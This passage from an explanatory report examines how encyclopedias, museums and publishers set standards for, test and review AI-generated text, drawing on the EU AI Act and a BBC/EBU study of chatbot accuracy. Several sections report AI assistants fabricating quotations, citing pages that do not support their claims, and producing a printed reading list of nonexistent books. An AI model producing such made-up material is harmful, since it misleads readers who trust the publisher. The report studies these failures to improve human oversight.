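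The answer has moved from the last sentence to the first. The note on the question is useful because other old jugs have faces too. The owner of a Toby jug, an English type from the 18th century in the shape of a seated man, can see at once that the answer is about a different kind of jug. "c." has become "centuries", and the tavern, the grumpiness and the cruel joke are gone.

The revised version also drops the comparison to beer mugs, because it was figurative. The comparison was also misleading, since people mostly used these jugs for storing and pouring, but the rules removed that error by luck. A literal statement that Bartmann jugs were drinking mugs would have broken none of the twelve rules. They govern how an answer presents its content, and the encyclopedia relies on its source restriction to keep that content accurate.

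### Why editing revealed more than discussion

Style came up in the first workshop and again when the editors presented their edits, but they stated several of their strongest rules, such as the one against addressing the reader, only when they saw the provocative answers. Enni and colleagues attribute this to tacit knowledge, which people use reliably but struggle to put into words. An experienced editor can see immediately that a sentence doesn't fit the house style without being able to state the principle in advance. If asked for her principles in the abstract, she will tend to repeat official policy or make up a reason afterwards.

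This is plausible, but a simpler explanation is that the prototype's real answers had the formal tone of the articles, so they gave the editors little reason to object to chattiness. Hardly anyone writes a rule against emojis before seeing one in a draft. If that is right, an institution's rules depend heavily on the bad examples it chooses. None of the twelve rules covers preserving uncertainty, although failing to do so was the jug label's main problem, and none of the four provocative styles was designed around false certainty. An answer that confidently settled an open question might have led to such a rule.

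The study can't separate these explanations because no comparison group spent the same time discussing style without examples. This may not matter much to an institution that wants to copy the method. A museum could give its editors twenty real drafts, plus a few with faults it particularly fears, and ask them to edit the drafts and explain their changes. It should also keep the requirement to justify each change from the list, because that shows where the written standard is incomplete.

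### Editors, managers and readers

The researchers had been working towards a conversational chatbot, but the editors gave them rules close to those for ordinary encyclopedia articles. The editors were prepared to lose some readers to keep a tone they thought fitting. One said, "it's okay for us to require our reader put in some work". The encyclopedia's management also considers trustworthiness essential, but it gives equal or perhaps greater weight to accessibility, especially for younger and less educated readers. It is more willing to accept an informal style to reach them.

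Enni and colleagues take the editors' conservatism as evidence that the method revealed the institution's actual values. It may also reflect who took part, since people who train newcomers in the existing guidelines are likely to recommend something similar. Either way, the editors had reasons to be conservative, because they are responsible for the text and a system that addresses readers personally has to guess what those readers know and feel. Management could reply that an accurate answer doesn't help a fifteen-year-old who stops reading it, and that she may well ask a general chatbot next.

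The two sides were closer on difficulty than on tone. The editors themselves asked for simpler wording, defined terms and a short answer at the top. What they refused was friendliness, storytelling and "you". Whether those things help readers to understand an encyclopedia is a factual question that neither side could answer from the workshops, because no readers took part. (Tests with readers of simplified text belong with the making of simpler versions.)

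Enni and colleagues suggest that editors should set the outer limits of responsible publishing and that managers, designers and users should decide the rest within those limits. That works when the limits leave room for what the others want. Here, the less formal style that management wants is partly outside the limits, so somebody has to decide whether to change them.

This encyclopedia's management owns the project and can override the standard or quietly neglect it without asking the editors. Enni and colleagues admit that the editors had influence but no power over the design. They recommend making the editors formal co-owners of the project, holding regular workshops to review new output, and giving the standard a constitution-like status, so that nobody could set it aside without a formal editorial process.

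Editors' control over the standard matters more for a chatbot than for articles. An editor who loses an argument about the style guide can still reject a bad article, but she doesn't review a chatbot's answers, so if management can set aside the standard, she has no other point at which to object. Editors with a full veto, however, could use it to keep a text hard to read for years. A reasonable compromise might let management change rules on tone after a test with readers, but require the editors' consent for changes to rules on sources, accuracy or the handling of doubt.

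The study covers one encyclopedia and five editors in total across both workshops. The researchers helped design the system, ran the workshops and wrote the account. They report that the format changed, but not how often the new answers follow the twelve rules or whether readers understand them better. The workshops are good evidence that a small group can produce a usable standard this way, but they don't show that the standard works or that another institution's editors would choose the same rules.

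### When no editor sees the text first

The encyclopedia needed its standard because a chatbot writes text on demand, so the institution has to make its editorial decisions before anyone asks a question.

Sweden's Nationalencyklopedin has built the assistant AI-Martin into its platform for schools and the general public. Enni and colleagues found no published standard for how the assistant represents articles or handles contested topics, though they understand that the encyclopedia is working on an editorial AI policy. Encyclopaedia Britannica restricts AI-generated articles but offers the public a chatbot, for which they also found no published guidelines. Both publishers may have good internal rules, but a teacher can't look up whether AI-Martin is supposed to mention when historians disagree.

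Store norske leksikon, a Norwegian encyclopedia, experimented with its own chatbot but decided not to launch it because the models "hallucinate too much" for the encyclopedia to put its name to the answers. Enni and colleagues cite a 2023 report for this, so the decision was about models that are now several generations old. The reason still seems sound, because with any newer model the encyclopedia would still have to decide whether it could answer for text it had not read. Enni and colleagues think it lacked a credible way to make the system follow its standards.

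Denmark's Lex is trying to meet that condition. It is developing a chatbot with Aarhus University that answers from Lex's own articles and always shows its sources. This is in some tension with Lex's ban on generated articles, because the chatbot will give readers generated prose under the encyclopedia's name. The difference can be defended, since a person wrote the underlying article and the reader can open it. But many readers won't, and one editor in the Nordic workshop thought that "you have to consider the chatbot to be part of the encyclopedia".

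Declining to launch also has a downside. If young readers ask a general assistant instead, they will still encounter errors, though not under the encyclopedia's name. How serious this is depends on how good the general assistants are.

### The broadcasters' study of AI assistants

BBC/EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is one of the largest international studies of that question, though it covers news rather than encyclopedic knowledge. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 real audience questions, such as "Who is the Pope?", to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Each request included an instruction to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, and broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their sites lifted the blocks.

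In total, 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They judged accuracy (including quotations), sourcing and context, and whether the answers separated opinion from fact or added opinions that the source did not contain. They called an accuracy issue significant if it could materially mislead a reader.

They found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers, and at least a minor issue in 81%. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers, such as cited pages that did not support the claim. Accuracy followed at 20% and context at 14%. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with those quotations, some of which the assistant had apparently made up.

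Gemini raised the headline figure a good deal. It had significant issues in 76% of its answers, mostly over sourcing, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall rate would be about a third. All four had significant accuracy issues in between 18% and 22% of their answers. The rate also varied with the type of question. Leaving sourcing aside, 48% of answers on whether Trump was starting a trade war had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers on how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Most encyclopedia questions are probably closer to the World Cup one.

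The raters also had a stake in the results. They worked for broadcasters that compete with these assistants for audiences, and the report calls for regulatory action. Blind rating and a second check of every significant issue reduce this concern but don't remove it. The report has no figure for how often a journalist's own short answer would fail the same test.

An encyclopedia that restricts its assistant to trusted sources can still get wrong answers. Copilot relied on a 2006 BBC article when it told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. Gemini used a Radio France comedy segment as a factual source for a serious question. Both sources were the broadcaster's own, so source restriction would not have prevented either mistake. The Nordic editors had the same fear about their old articles. Before an institution lets a chatbot search its archive, it has to mark what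 is outdated, satirical or otherwise unfit to quote.

Across 3,113 questions, including extra ones that some broadcasters added, the assistants also declined to answer only 17. An encyclopedia can do better with a standard that names the subjects its chatbot must decline, and a ready-made reply for questions its articles don't answer.

These results are from mid-2025, when ChatGPT still ran on GPT-4o. The assistants were already improving. In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% six months later, even though the first round used paid versions of most assistants. EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no further round appears to have been published by early October 2026.

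Other organisations have since run tests with different questions and grading methods, so their figures can't extend the broadcasters' series. In May 2026, the start-up Forum AI released a study of more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. According to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error. Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, so some of the reported errors may be grading mistakes.

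Other results were better. NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard asked chatbots 30 questions based on false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran (*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). The chatbots correctly debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time and did better than traditional search engines. The British charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* analyses the answers to 22 of those questions. Many answers were reliable, and none repeated the core misinformation around the sensitive topics, but chatbots sometimes presented old information as current or gave a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere.

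None of these figures is an estimate for AI-Martin or Lex's chatbot, which draw on edited articles. But they make the case against launching weaker than it was in 2023 and give encyclopedias a list of faults to test for.

### Tests in place of review

The toolkit that BBC/EBU published with the study is a good start for such a list. It classifies the errors that assistants make, including unverifiable claims about sources, an over-confident tone, refusals to answer legitimate questions, and answers that change with the question's wording. An institution can write several test questions for each type and add types of its own. For the bearded jug, it might ask who made it (the answer must keep the doubt about Frechen), why the original handle is so worn (the answer must point out that the handle is modern), and what the jug would fetch at auction (the assistant must decline to answer).

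Asking each question once is not enough, because answers vary from one run to the next. If a system gets a question wrong one time in ten, asking it ten times instead of once raises the chance of revealing the fault from 10% to about 65%.

A chatbot that passes every test question may still make many errors in use. Suppose it gives acceptable answers to 150 different test questions. If 2% of its answers were faulty, it would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 150, so the institution can be fairly confident that the true error rate is below 2%, but not that it is much lower. At 50,000 questions a year, 2% is 1,000 faulty answers. The calculation holds only if the test questions resemble what readers ask. The Nordic researchers were right to start from real users' questions, which included train departures, a topic few editors would have thought to test an encyclopedia on.

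The questions also become less useful with repeated use, because developers who keep adjusting the instructions until the system passes may fix those 150 answers and little else. The editors should therefore withhold some questions from the developers and add new ones from the logs each month. A second model can help mark the answers if an editor checks a sample of its marks.

The institution should decide which test results would stop a launch before anyone sees them. It might tolerate a few breaches of the rule against figurative language, but no fabricated quotations and no answers about a sacred object that a community has asked it to withhold. Someone with editorial responsibility needs the power to keep the chatbot offline and to take it down if it fails a later test, a power the editors at the Nordic encyclopedia did not have.

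## What counts as human control over a published text

An institution that has an editor review texts before publication has to decide how thorough that review must be to count as control. Signing an unread draft clearly isn't enough, while a curator who spends an hour checking a label against its file has done what most people would expect. Much everyday review falls between the two. The European Union now has a legal test for control, two philosophers have proposed a broader one, and the US Copyright Office uses a third that measures something different.

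### The exception for reviewed text

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has required organisations to disclose when AI generated or altered a text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Texts published before that date need no label, but a museum that generated drafts in spring 2026 and publishes them now must meet both conditions or label them.

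Article 50(4) doesn't explain what counts as review. The European Commission, the EU's executive, does so in its guidelines, the *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026), whose content it approved on 20 July 2026. They appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 November, according to *Label Me This* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Jones Walker. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission intends them to shape how national authorities enforce the rules, as Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* points out. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the lower of the two is the maximum.

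The duty falls on the deployer, which is whoever uses an AI system under their own authority. If a curator uses a chatbot at work, the museum is the deployer. It is still the deployer if it pays a freelancer to run the system on its behalf. A company that commissions an advertisement without deciding whether or how the agency uses AI is not a deployer. By the same reasoning, a museum that buys an essay from a critic who privately uses a chatbot may not be one either. Museums outside the EU must comply if they direct such texts at readers inside it.

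Review removes the disclosure duty only for text, so a deepfake needs a disclosure however carefully someone has checked it. The Act defines a deepfake as an image, recording or video, generated or altered by AI, that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. If a museum generates a realistic photograph of its bearded jug with the original handle, it will probably have to tell visitors that the picture is artificial, even if the curator has confirmed every detail. If the work is evidently artistic, the museum must still disclose this, but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. Advice to museums can easily obscure the difference between text and images, because the Act's sentence about text refers to reviewed "AI-generated content", which is a broader term.

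### Which cultural texts the rule covers

The Commission considers a text published if a fairly large and indeterminate number of unrelated people could read it, at once or one after another, whether or not they pay. A newsletter for 5,000 museum members probably qualifies, while an email to the nine members of an acquisitions committee doesn't. Mondaq's *Commission Assesses Code Of Practice On Transparency Of AI-generated Content* describes the duty as applying regardless of audience size, which seems wrong for text. The text must also aim to inform, by communicating knowledge, opinions or facts. Its subject must be relevant to society at large, even if only locally, and merit public debate or scrutiny. The Commission's list of such subjects includes politics, public services, health, and cultural developments that people may want to debate.

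None of the Commission's examples of public-interest text comes from a museum, so museums have to reason from examples in other fields. A wall label is published and meant to inform, but few people would claim that the date of a stoneware jug merits public debate. Museums and governments are openly arguing over the return of objects like a carved figure that a colonial officer brought home in 1897, so a label about that figure can have a different legal status from the jug's label, even in the same room.

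Encyclopedias have this problem on a larger scale. The rule covers an article on vaccination but probably not one on a medieval potter, and sorting 200,000 articles this way would be a large project. An exhibition review counts as informing the public, since the Commission includes opinions. It is unclear, though, whether a routine review of a watercolour show deals with a matter of public interest. If the reviewer discusses whether the museum should have taken its sponsor's money, the review almost certainly does.

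The Commission says the rule covers an AI-generated, self-published book on climate change but not AI-generated fantasy novels. It also excludes advertising copy that makes no claims about subjects such as health or sustainability, so most notices of talks and concerts are probably exempt. An institution that is unsure whether the rule covers a text rarely needs to decide, because it can comply by reviewing the text properly or labelling it.

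A chatbot's reply generally doesn't count as published. The Commission's example is a news summary that only the person who asked for it can see. The answers that the assistant AI-Martin gives to Swedish pupils would therefore need neither review nor a label under Article 50(4), although Article 50(1) separately requires a chatbot's provider to make sure people know they are dealing with AI. This is odd for readers, because an encyclopedia must review or label an AI-written article on vaccination but may give thousands of people unreviewed answers on the same subject, one at a time, through a chatbot.

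The exclusion seems to depend on each answer having a single reader. If the encyclopedia saved popular answers and showed them to later visitors, many people could read them in succession, and the rule would probably apply. The rule already applies to automatic summaries that every visitor to a news site can see, like those on HuffPost Greece, if the subject is of public interest. The Commission's examples include an AI-generated summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision.

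### What the Commission accepts as review

The Commission defines human review as a deliberate examination of a text's substance by at least one person with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. The review must at least include fact-checking. Editorial control means that a responsible editor exercises control in practice and has the authority to approve, change or reject the substance of a text, for instance because its facts are wrong or its sources untrustworthy. Either human review or editorial control is enough to meet the first condition.

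The Commission does not count correcting only spelling and grammar as human review, nor approving a text quickly without engaging with its content. Having an editorial policy is not enough either, and neither is having software review the text. One of the Commission's examples of failure is an article that one AI system writes and another edits, before a person superficially checks the grammar.

The Cleveland Museum of Art uses a program to score image descriptions, and those above a threshold go online before anyone has read them. If the museum published public-interest text this way in the EU, the text would not qualify for the exception, for the same reason. Reading a sample would not qualify the remaining texts, because the exception depends on whether the text itself has been reviewed.

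The Commission sets strict standards for the reviewer's work, but its definition of human review oddly omits the authority to reject a text, which its definition of editorial control includes. On a literal reading, a text would still have undergone human review if a freelance historian checked every fact and objected to a paragraph, but the museum published it anyway. A court might well reject this reading, since a review protects nobody if the museum ignores it.

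The exception also lapses if AI makes a substantive change after the editor has signed off. Suppose a curator approves a text about the carved figure, and the museum's website then automatically shortens it for phones and rewrites it for children. The museum has to treat both versions as AI-generated, however well the curator checked the original. Publishers can usually avoid this by putting the review last, as Aftenposten does with its generated summaries. Software that rewrites pages on its own schedule is harder to manage, because staff may not notice the changes.

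The Commission doesn't precisely define a substantive change. Fixing a typing error presumably isn't one. Deleting the word "probably" from an attribution should count, because the museum then claims more than the curator approved.

Under the second condition, a person or organisation must hold ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, including the review. The Commission expects institutions to publish the identity and contact details of that person or organisation, but accepts them in a website's terms and conditions or a printed colophon. Someone reading a reviewed text on a gallery wall may therefore see no mention of AI and have to search to find out who is responsible for the text.

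Jones Walker reads the exception as removing the need for a label if a human takes real responsibility for the text's accuracy. That reading is fair, but review can't fully replace a label, because only the label shows readers where a text came from.

### What institutions have to document

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* gives organisations a voluntary way to show that they comply. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 June 2026. Commitment 4 covers human review and editorial control.

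Media companies that are already subject to editorial standards and media regulation can keep their existing procedures. This probably applies to a cultural magazine but not to a museum. All other organisations that sign must have a policy for reviewing texts before publication, in proportion to their size and resources. The policy must give the name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility, and an overview of the measures and staff devoted to review. The organisation must also publish contact details for the responsible person, body or function.

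A museum doesn't have to document individual reviews. This spares small museums a lot of paperwork, but it also means that the documents describe how review is supposed to happen, not whether it did. The overview of staff can still indicate whether reviewers have enough time. If a museum publishes 600 AI-drafted texts a month and lists one part-time editor with 80 hours to review them, she has eight minutes for each. Even without records of individual reviews, an inspector could doubt that she checks the facts in all 600.

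The law firm Morais Leitão's briefing *European Commission confirms the Code of Practice as an appropriate instrument* (2026) recommends keeping an audit trail. This seems wise for contested texts, because a museum that receives a complaint about a label will want to show how it was written and reviewed.

Morais Leitão reports that the Commission found the Code adequate on 8 July 2026 and that the AI Board, which represents the member states, endorsed this the next day. In December, Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) still described the Code as recognised. Mondaq adds that formal approval through an implementing act may follow.

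Signing the Code isn't conclusive proof of compliance, since authorities can still examine an organisation's practices. Organisations that don't sign can comply by other means, but the Commission expects them to compare their measures with the Code's and warns that they may get more requests for information.

### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out a broader test, with two conditions, in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They were writing mainly about autonomous weapons, when many people wanted humans to keep "meaningful control" of them but nobody had a settled account of what that meant. The first condition, tracking, requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. The second, tracing, requires that people can trace an outcome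 to at least one person involved in the system's design or use who is in a position to understand what the system can do and recognises that others may justifiably hold them responsible for its effects.

In publishing, tracking means that a text would change if the evidence changed. The catalogue card for the bearded jug reads "Frechen? c. 1600". Without the question mark, the museum could justifiably publish a more confident label. If it would publish the same label with or without the question mark, its process doesn't respond to the cataloguer's doubt, even if a curator signed the label.

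This test doesn't require anyone to look at each text. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a person's involvement at the moment of action isn't enough for meaningful control and isn't always necessary. An encyclopedia might therefore have meaningful control over a chatbot if tests show that it preserves uncertainty and declines to discuss forbidden subjects, and if the responsible editor understands how it tends to fail. An editor who approves 300 labels without reading them has very little control over them.

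Tracing resembles the EU's editorial responsibility but is stricter, because it requires a person who understands the model that wrote the text. A publishing company can hold legal responsibility for a text without employing any such person.

The account is harder to apply when people in an institution disagree. At the Nordic encyclopedia, editors and managers differed over how informal the chatbot should be. A chatbot that responded to one group's reasons would not have responded to the other's, and tracking alone can't determine whose reasons should take priority.

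Tracking also comes in degrees. A museum's process might catch nine wrong dates in ten but only half of the lost question marks. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't give a threshold, so the museum would have to set one according to the harm an error could do. It can measure its own catch rate by putting known errors into a few drafts and counting how many the reviewer misses, as long as somebody removes the missed ones before publication.

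### Control as authorship

American copyright protects only what humans create. In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2: Copyrightability* (2025), the US Copyright Office considered when a person controls AI-generated expression enough to be its author. It concluded that, with the systems then generally available, instructions alone didn't give a person enough control.

Its example is an image of a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The prompt was long and detailed, but it left the cat's breed, pose and expression to the system. The system also added a human hand holding the newspaper, although the prompt had not mentioned one.

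Someone who revises an instruction fifty times and keeps the best result has still only accepted the system's interpretation, which in the Office's view isn't the same as creating the expression. Some people objected that Jackson Pollock couldn't predict exactly where his paint would land either. The Office replied that the test is how much a person controls, not whether the result is predictable. It noted that Pollock chose the colours, the number of layers and the placement of each addition, and carried out those choices with his own movements.

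A person can be the author of what she contributes. This includes text she wrote that remains perceptible in the output, her creative changes to generated text, and her creative selection or arrangement of generated text.

A text can meet the EU's standard for human review but fail the Copyright Office's test for human authorship, or the reverse. A curator who checks every statement in a generated label against good sources, finds no errors and approves it unchanged has done what the Commission asks of a reviewer, but under the Copyright Office's approach she is not the label's author. If a copywriter rewrites a generated account of an air raid in her own vivid prose without checking any sources, she may be the author of most of the result, even though nobody has reviewed it.

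Authorship doesn't reliably show whether an institution controls the accuracy of its texts. It matters more in criticism and literature, where readers want to know whose judgement and sentences they are reading. A magazine could check every fact in an AI-generated exhibition review and still have no critic who holds the opinions in it. Authorship also matters commercially, because in the United States a publisher may be unable to stop others from copying passages that no human wrote.

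### Blame without control

All three tests assume that a person in charge makes a process better. Madeleine Clare Elish and Ben Green have each given reasons to doubt this.

Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" and developed it in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, Elish argues, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame, which protects the system even if the operator had little control over it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. An indicator in the control room showed only that the system had sent a valve the signal to close. The operators took it to mean that the valve was closed, but it was stuck open. A reviewer is in a similar position when given a fluent draft with a green tick from an automatic fact-checker but no access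 to the file.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies. Green concludes that people are mostly unable to do what these policies ask of them, so the policies create a false sense of security. Agencies can adopt faulty systems and avoid answering for that decision by pointing to the human overseer.

Article 50(4) could encourage superficial review. An institution that expects readers to dislike an AI label can avoid one by reviewing the text, so it may be tempted to do the minimum that looks like review. Suppose a museum would publish at most 100 drafts without review, and 10% of them contain an error. It then appoints a reviewer who catches half of the errors, feels safe and publishes 500 texts. The share of faulty texts falls from 10% to 5%, but their number rises from 10 to 25. This may still be a good decision, since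 readers get 475 accurate texts instead of 90, but the museum can now blame the reviewer for the errors that remain.

The EU rules give the reviewer some protection. The Commission doesn't accept cursory approval, and it treats the museum as the deployer, so a fine for a missing label should go to the museum, not to her. But the museum can still discipline her, and because the Code doesn't require records of individual reviews, she may be unable to show that she had only four minutes for the text.

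Green's evidence applies only partly to publishing, because a curator with a good file can often look up the right answer. Many of the algorithms he discusses make predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, which the official overseeing them can't check this way. His objection is stronger when the file contains little information or the reviewer trusts the machine too readily. Experiments can measure how often reviewers miss errors in practice.

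Green's alternative would require an agency to show that an algorithm suits the task and that evidence supports the planned oversight, and then submit this case to public review. A museum could do something similar on a small scale by testing its review process on 30 drafts before generating 3,000, and cancelling the full batch if the reviewers miss too much.

Elish's argument suggests that responsibility should rest with whoever sets the workload. If a director decides that one editor will check 600 texts a month, the director should answer for the errors the editor misses. The website should also name the director as the responsible person, because naming someone who had no say in the workload isn't much use.

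McClune (2026) argues in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop is probably you* that the human in the loop needs a real job, and that oversight should cost a little at the start and save a great deal later. The saving is plausible for a printed catalogue, where one wrong caption can mean a correction slip in every copy. It is less certain for a web page that someone can correct in a minute, so a manager who looks only at costs may decide that careful review isn't worth paying for.

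### A checklist and three reviews

An institution can reasonably treat a reviewer's approval as control only if the following conditions are met. They draw on the legal test, the philosophical test and the objections.

| Condition | What to ask |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | Could she recognise a likely error in this subject, and does she know what kinds of error the model makes? |
| Time | Is there enough time to check the claims in the text? |
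| Sources | Can she open the documents behind the draft, and are they good enough to show that it is wrong? |
| Authority to reject | Does the text stay unpublished until she approves it? |
| Accountability | Does a named person answer for the text, and does that person control the reviewer's time and resources? |

The Commission's tests cover most of this, but they address reviewing time only indirectly, through the staffing overview in the Code. An institution can estimate the time needed fairly easily. A 300-word text might contain 20 checkable claims, which would take 40 minutes to check at two minutes each. If the rota allows only five minutes, the institution can tell in advance that the reviewer will skip most of the claims.

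In the first invented review, a city museum's plan to close a wing for two years has caused a row in the local press. A model drafts a 400-word web page about the closure from the board's decision and a surveyor's report. The head of buildings, who commissioned the survey, spends 50 minutes checking the page against both documents. She finds that the draft gives the cost of the first phase as the cost of the whole project, corrects the figure, and holds the page back for a day until the finance office confirms it. The director, whom the website names as the responsible person, had freed the head of buildings' morning for the review. No software changes the page afterwards. This review meets all five conditions, so the museum doesn't have to label the page.

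In the second case, a regional heritage agency generates 240 short texts about historic buildings that face demolition. A junior editor has four hours on Friday to review them, one minute each. Her background is in marketing, and she has no access to the building records. She corrects some commas and flags two texts that look strange. At midnight the publishing system puts all 240 online, including the two she flagged. The agency has a written review policy and its website names an editorial board, but the editor lacks the knowledge, time, sources and authority to control anything, and the board never asked how long the job would take. The review fails, and the agency should have labelled the texts, since people are likely to debate whether historic buildings should come down. The board should answer for any errors in them.

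In the third case, a cultural magazine uses an AI model to draft a 900-word article on a dispute over who owns a collection of Ottoman carpets. The editor-in-chief sends it to a retired professor who knows the collection better than anyone. She reads it closely for half an hour without checking any sources, corrects two dates and a mistranslated term, and recommends publication. The editor-in-chief, who can reject the article and is publicly accountable for it, publishes it on the professor's advice.

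The review meets the conditions of knowledge, authority and accountability, so the dispute is about time and sources. The magazine can point out that the Commission gives academic peer review as an example of human review, and that peer reviewers often judge a manuscript from what they already know. It may also rely on its existing editorial procedures as a media company, which may never have required more for an expert's article. The professor probably protects readers better than a careful amateur with many documents would.

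However, fact-checking is the Commission's minimum, and hardly anyone can confirm from memory that a quotation from an 1894 letter is genuine. The professor's expertise might even mislead her, because an invented quotation that sounds like the letter's author would seem right to her. Her review looks sufficient for the history of the carpets, but not for the quotations, the citations or the details of recent court filings. An assistant could check those against the documents in perhaps an hour, and the editor-in-chief should have waited for that check. A label would have settled the legal question, but any false quotation would still have been printed.

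## Checking a draft before publication

The professor who read the carpet article checked it against her memory. Checking against documents takes longer, and the order of the steps matters because a fluent draft influences what a reviewer looks for. The reviewer should read the sources before the draft, then split the draft into claims, trace each claim to a source, check quotations and names against the originals, look for omissions, and judge tone and framing last.

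### An inn sign in six steps

In an invented example, a town museum owns an old inn sign with a swan on it, and the file contains four documents. The 1926 accession register reads "Sign of the Swan inn, Bridge Street. Oil on oak. Bought of Mrs Ellen Cobb, landlady, on the closing of the house." There is a letter from Mrs Cobb to the curator. A page from the inn's account book for 1841 records a payment "to Thomas Hale of this town, coach painter, for painting at the Swan". In a 1987 report, a conservator noted holes from an iron bracket and found that someone had repainted the swan's head and neck after a fire in 1902. From these documents, a model drafts 80 words:

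> This sign once hung outside the Swan, an inn on Bridge Street. Thomas Hale, a local coach painter, made it in oil on oak in 1836. It shows a white swan with a long, curving neck gliding across dark water. When the inn closed in 1926, its last landlady, Ellen Cobb, sold the sign to the museum. She wrote that "travellers looked for the swan before they looked for the church". Small holes show where the sign's iron bracket was.

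The reviewer spends ten minutes with the file before she opens the draft, and notes what a visitor ought to learn, including the repainting. If she had read the draft first, she would probably have looked for Thomas Hale in the account book, found him there and felt reassured.

Next she splits the draft into claims that can be true or false independently, then traces each one. The second sentence contains three claims, and someone who checks only whole sentences may see Hale's name in the account book and accept all three.

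| Claim | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The sign hung outside the Swan | Register | Supported |
| The Swan was an inn on Bridge Street | Register | Supported |
| Hale was a local coach painter | Account book | Supported |
| Hale made the sign | Account book mentions only "painting at the Swan" | Unsupported |
| He made it in 1836 | None | Unsupported |
| The sign is oil on oak | Register | Supported |
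| It shows a white swan on dark water | The sign itself | Supported |
| Ellen Cobb was the last landlady | Register | Supported |
| She sold the sign to the museum in 1926 | Register | Supported |
| The inn closed at that time | Register | Supported |
| She wrote the quoted words | Typed copy of her letter | Check the original |
| The holes come from an iron bracket | Conservator's report | Supported |

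Hale may have painted the sign in 1841, or he may have painted the doors. Unless the reviewer can find a source for the attribution and the date, she removes them. She doesn't need to show that they are false.

She checks the quotation against the handwritten letter, because the model worked from a typed copy and a typist can skip a line. The words match. She also compares the spelling of Mrs Cobb's name with the signature. Names of living experts need a different check, because being quoted in an earlier article doesn't prove that an expert is genuine. Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, describes a supposed art therapist, "Dr Eleni Nicolaou", whom Forbes, Vice, Glamour and others quoted more than 30 times in a few months. A press-enquiry service has since removed her profile because her details were false. An editor who looked her up would have found many articles quoting her but no sign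 of her practice.

Tracing starts from what the draft contains, so it can't reveal omissions. The reviewer also checks whether each fact in the file would change how a visitor understands a sentence that is staying in the draft. The payment to Hale wouldn't, but the repainting would, because the label draws attention to the curving neck, which dates from after 1902.

Tone comes last, since there is no point in polishing a sentence that has to go. "Proud" tells visitors what to feel about the bird, so she cuts it along with the rest of the description, and the label now reads:

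> This sign once hung outside the Swan, an inn on Bridge Street. The museum does not know who painted it, or when. After a fire in 1902, someone repainted the swan's head and neck. Ellen Cobb, the last landlady, sold the sign to the museum in 1926. She wrote that "travellers looked for the swan before they looked for the church".

At two minutes per claim, the tracing takes 24 minutes and the whole review about 40. A curator who knew the file could have written the label in that time. If the reviewer has only fifteen minutes, she should check the dates, attributions and quotations, and skim the conservator's report for anything the label should mention.

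### Three failures in print

On 18 May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times carried a supplement called "Heat Index" with a summer reading list of 15 books. Axios' *Sun-Times fallout* (2025) notes that the first ten books do not exist. The list opened with "Tidewater Dreams", which it credited to Isabel Allende, a real novelist who never wrote a book with that title. The other five books were real but old, and CBS News points out that the list itself dated two of them to the 1950s, which is odd for a summer reading guide.

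Three parties could have checked the list. PRNEWS's *News Outlets Respond to AI-Generated Summer Reading List Insert* quotes Marco Buscaglia, the freelancer who used AI to write it, as saying that he does check such material but "totally missed it" this time. King Features, the syndicate that sold the supplement, said it had a strict policy against using AI to create content and that Buscaglia had not disclosed his use of it, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Chicago Sun-Times issues response after publication of fake book list*. But a ban on AI is no substitute for checking that the books exist. Nobody at Chicago Public Media, the newspaper's owner, reviewed the supplement. A vice president told 404 Media, in *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*, that the company had wrongly assumed the supplier had an editorial process.

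That assumption had come up before. In *What the Sun-Times' AI blunder says about the future of journalism*, Telander quotes the chief executive, who wrote that when she started in September 2024, staff asked her whether to keep publishing these supplements, and she quickly approved them without looking into them deeply. The company has since said it will hold licensed content to its own editorial standards (statement reproduced in Capitol Fax's *Sun-Times in AI flap*, 2025).

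Searching for each of the fifteen titles, perhaps fifteen minutes' work, would have shown that some were invented. An editor who looked up only the writers' names might have missed this, because the writers credited with the invented titles were presumably all real, as Allende is. An editor who checked only the last five books would have found nothing wrong. eWeek reports that The Atlantic also found fabricated quotations, experts and citations elsewhere in the supplement.

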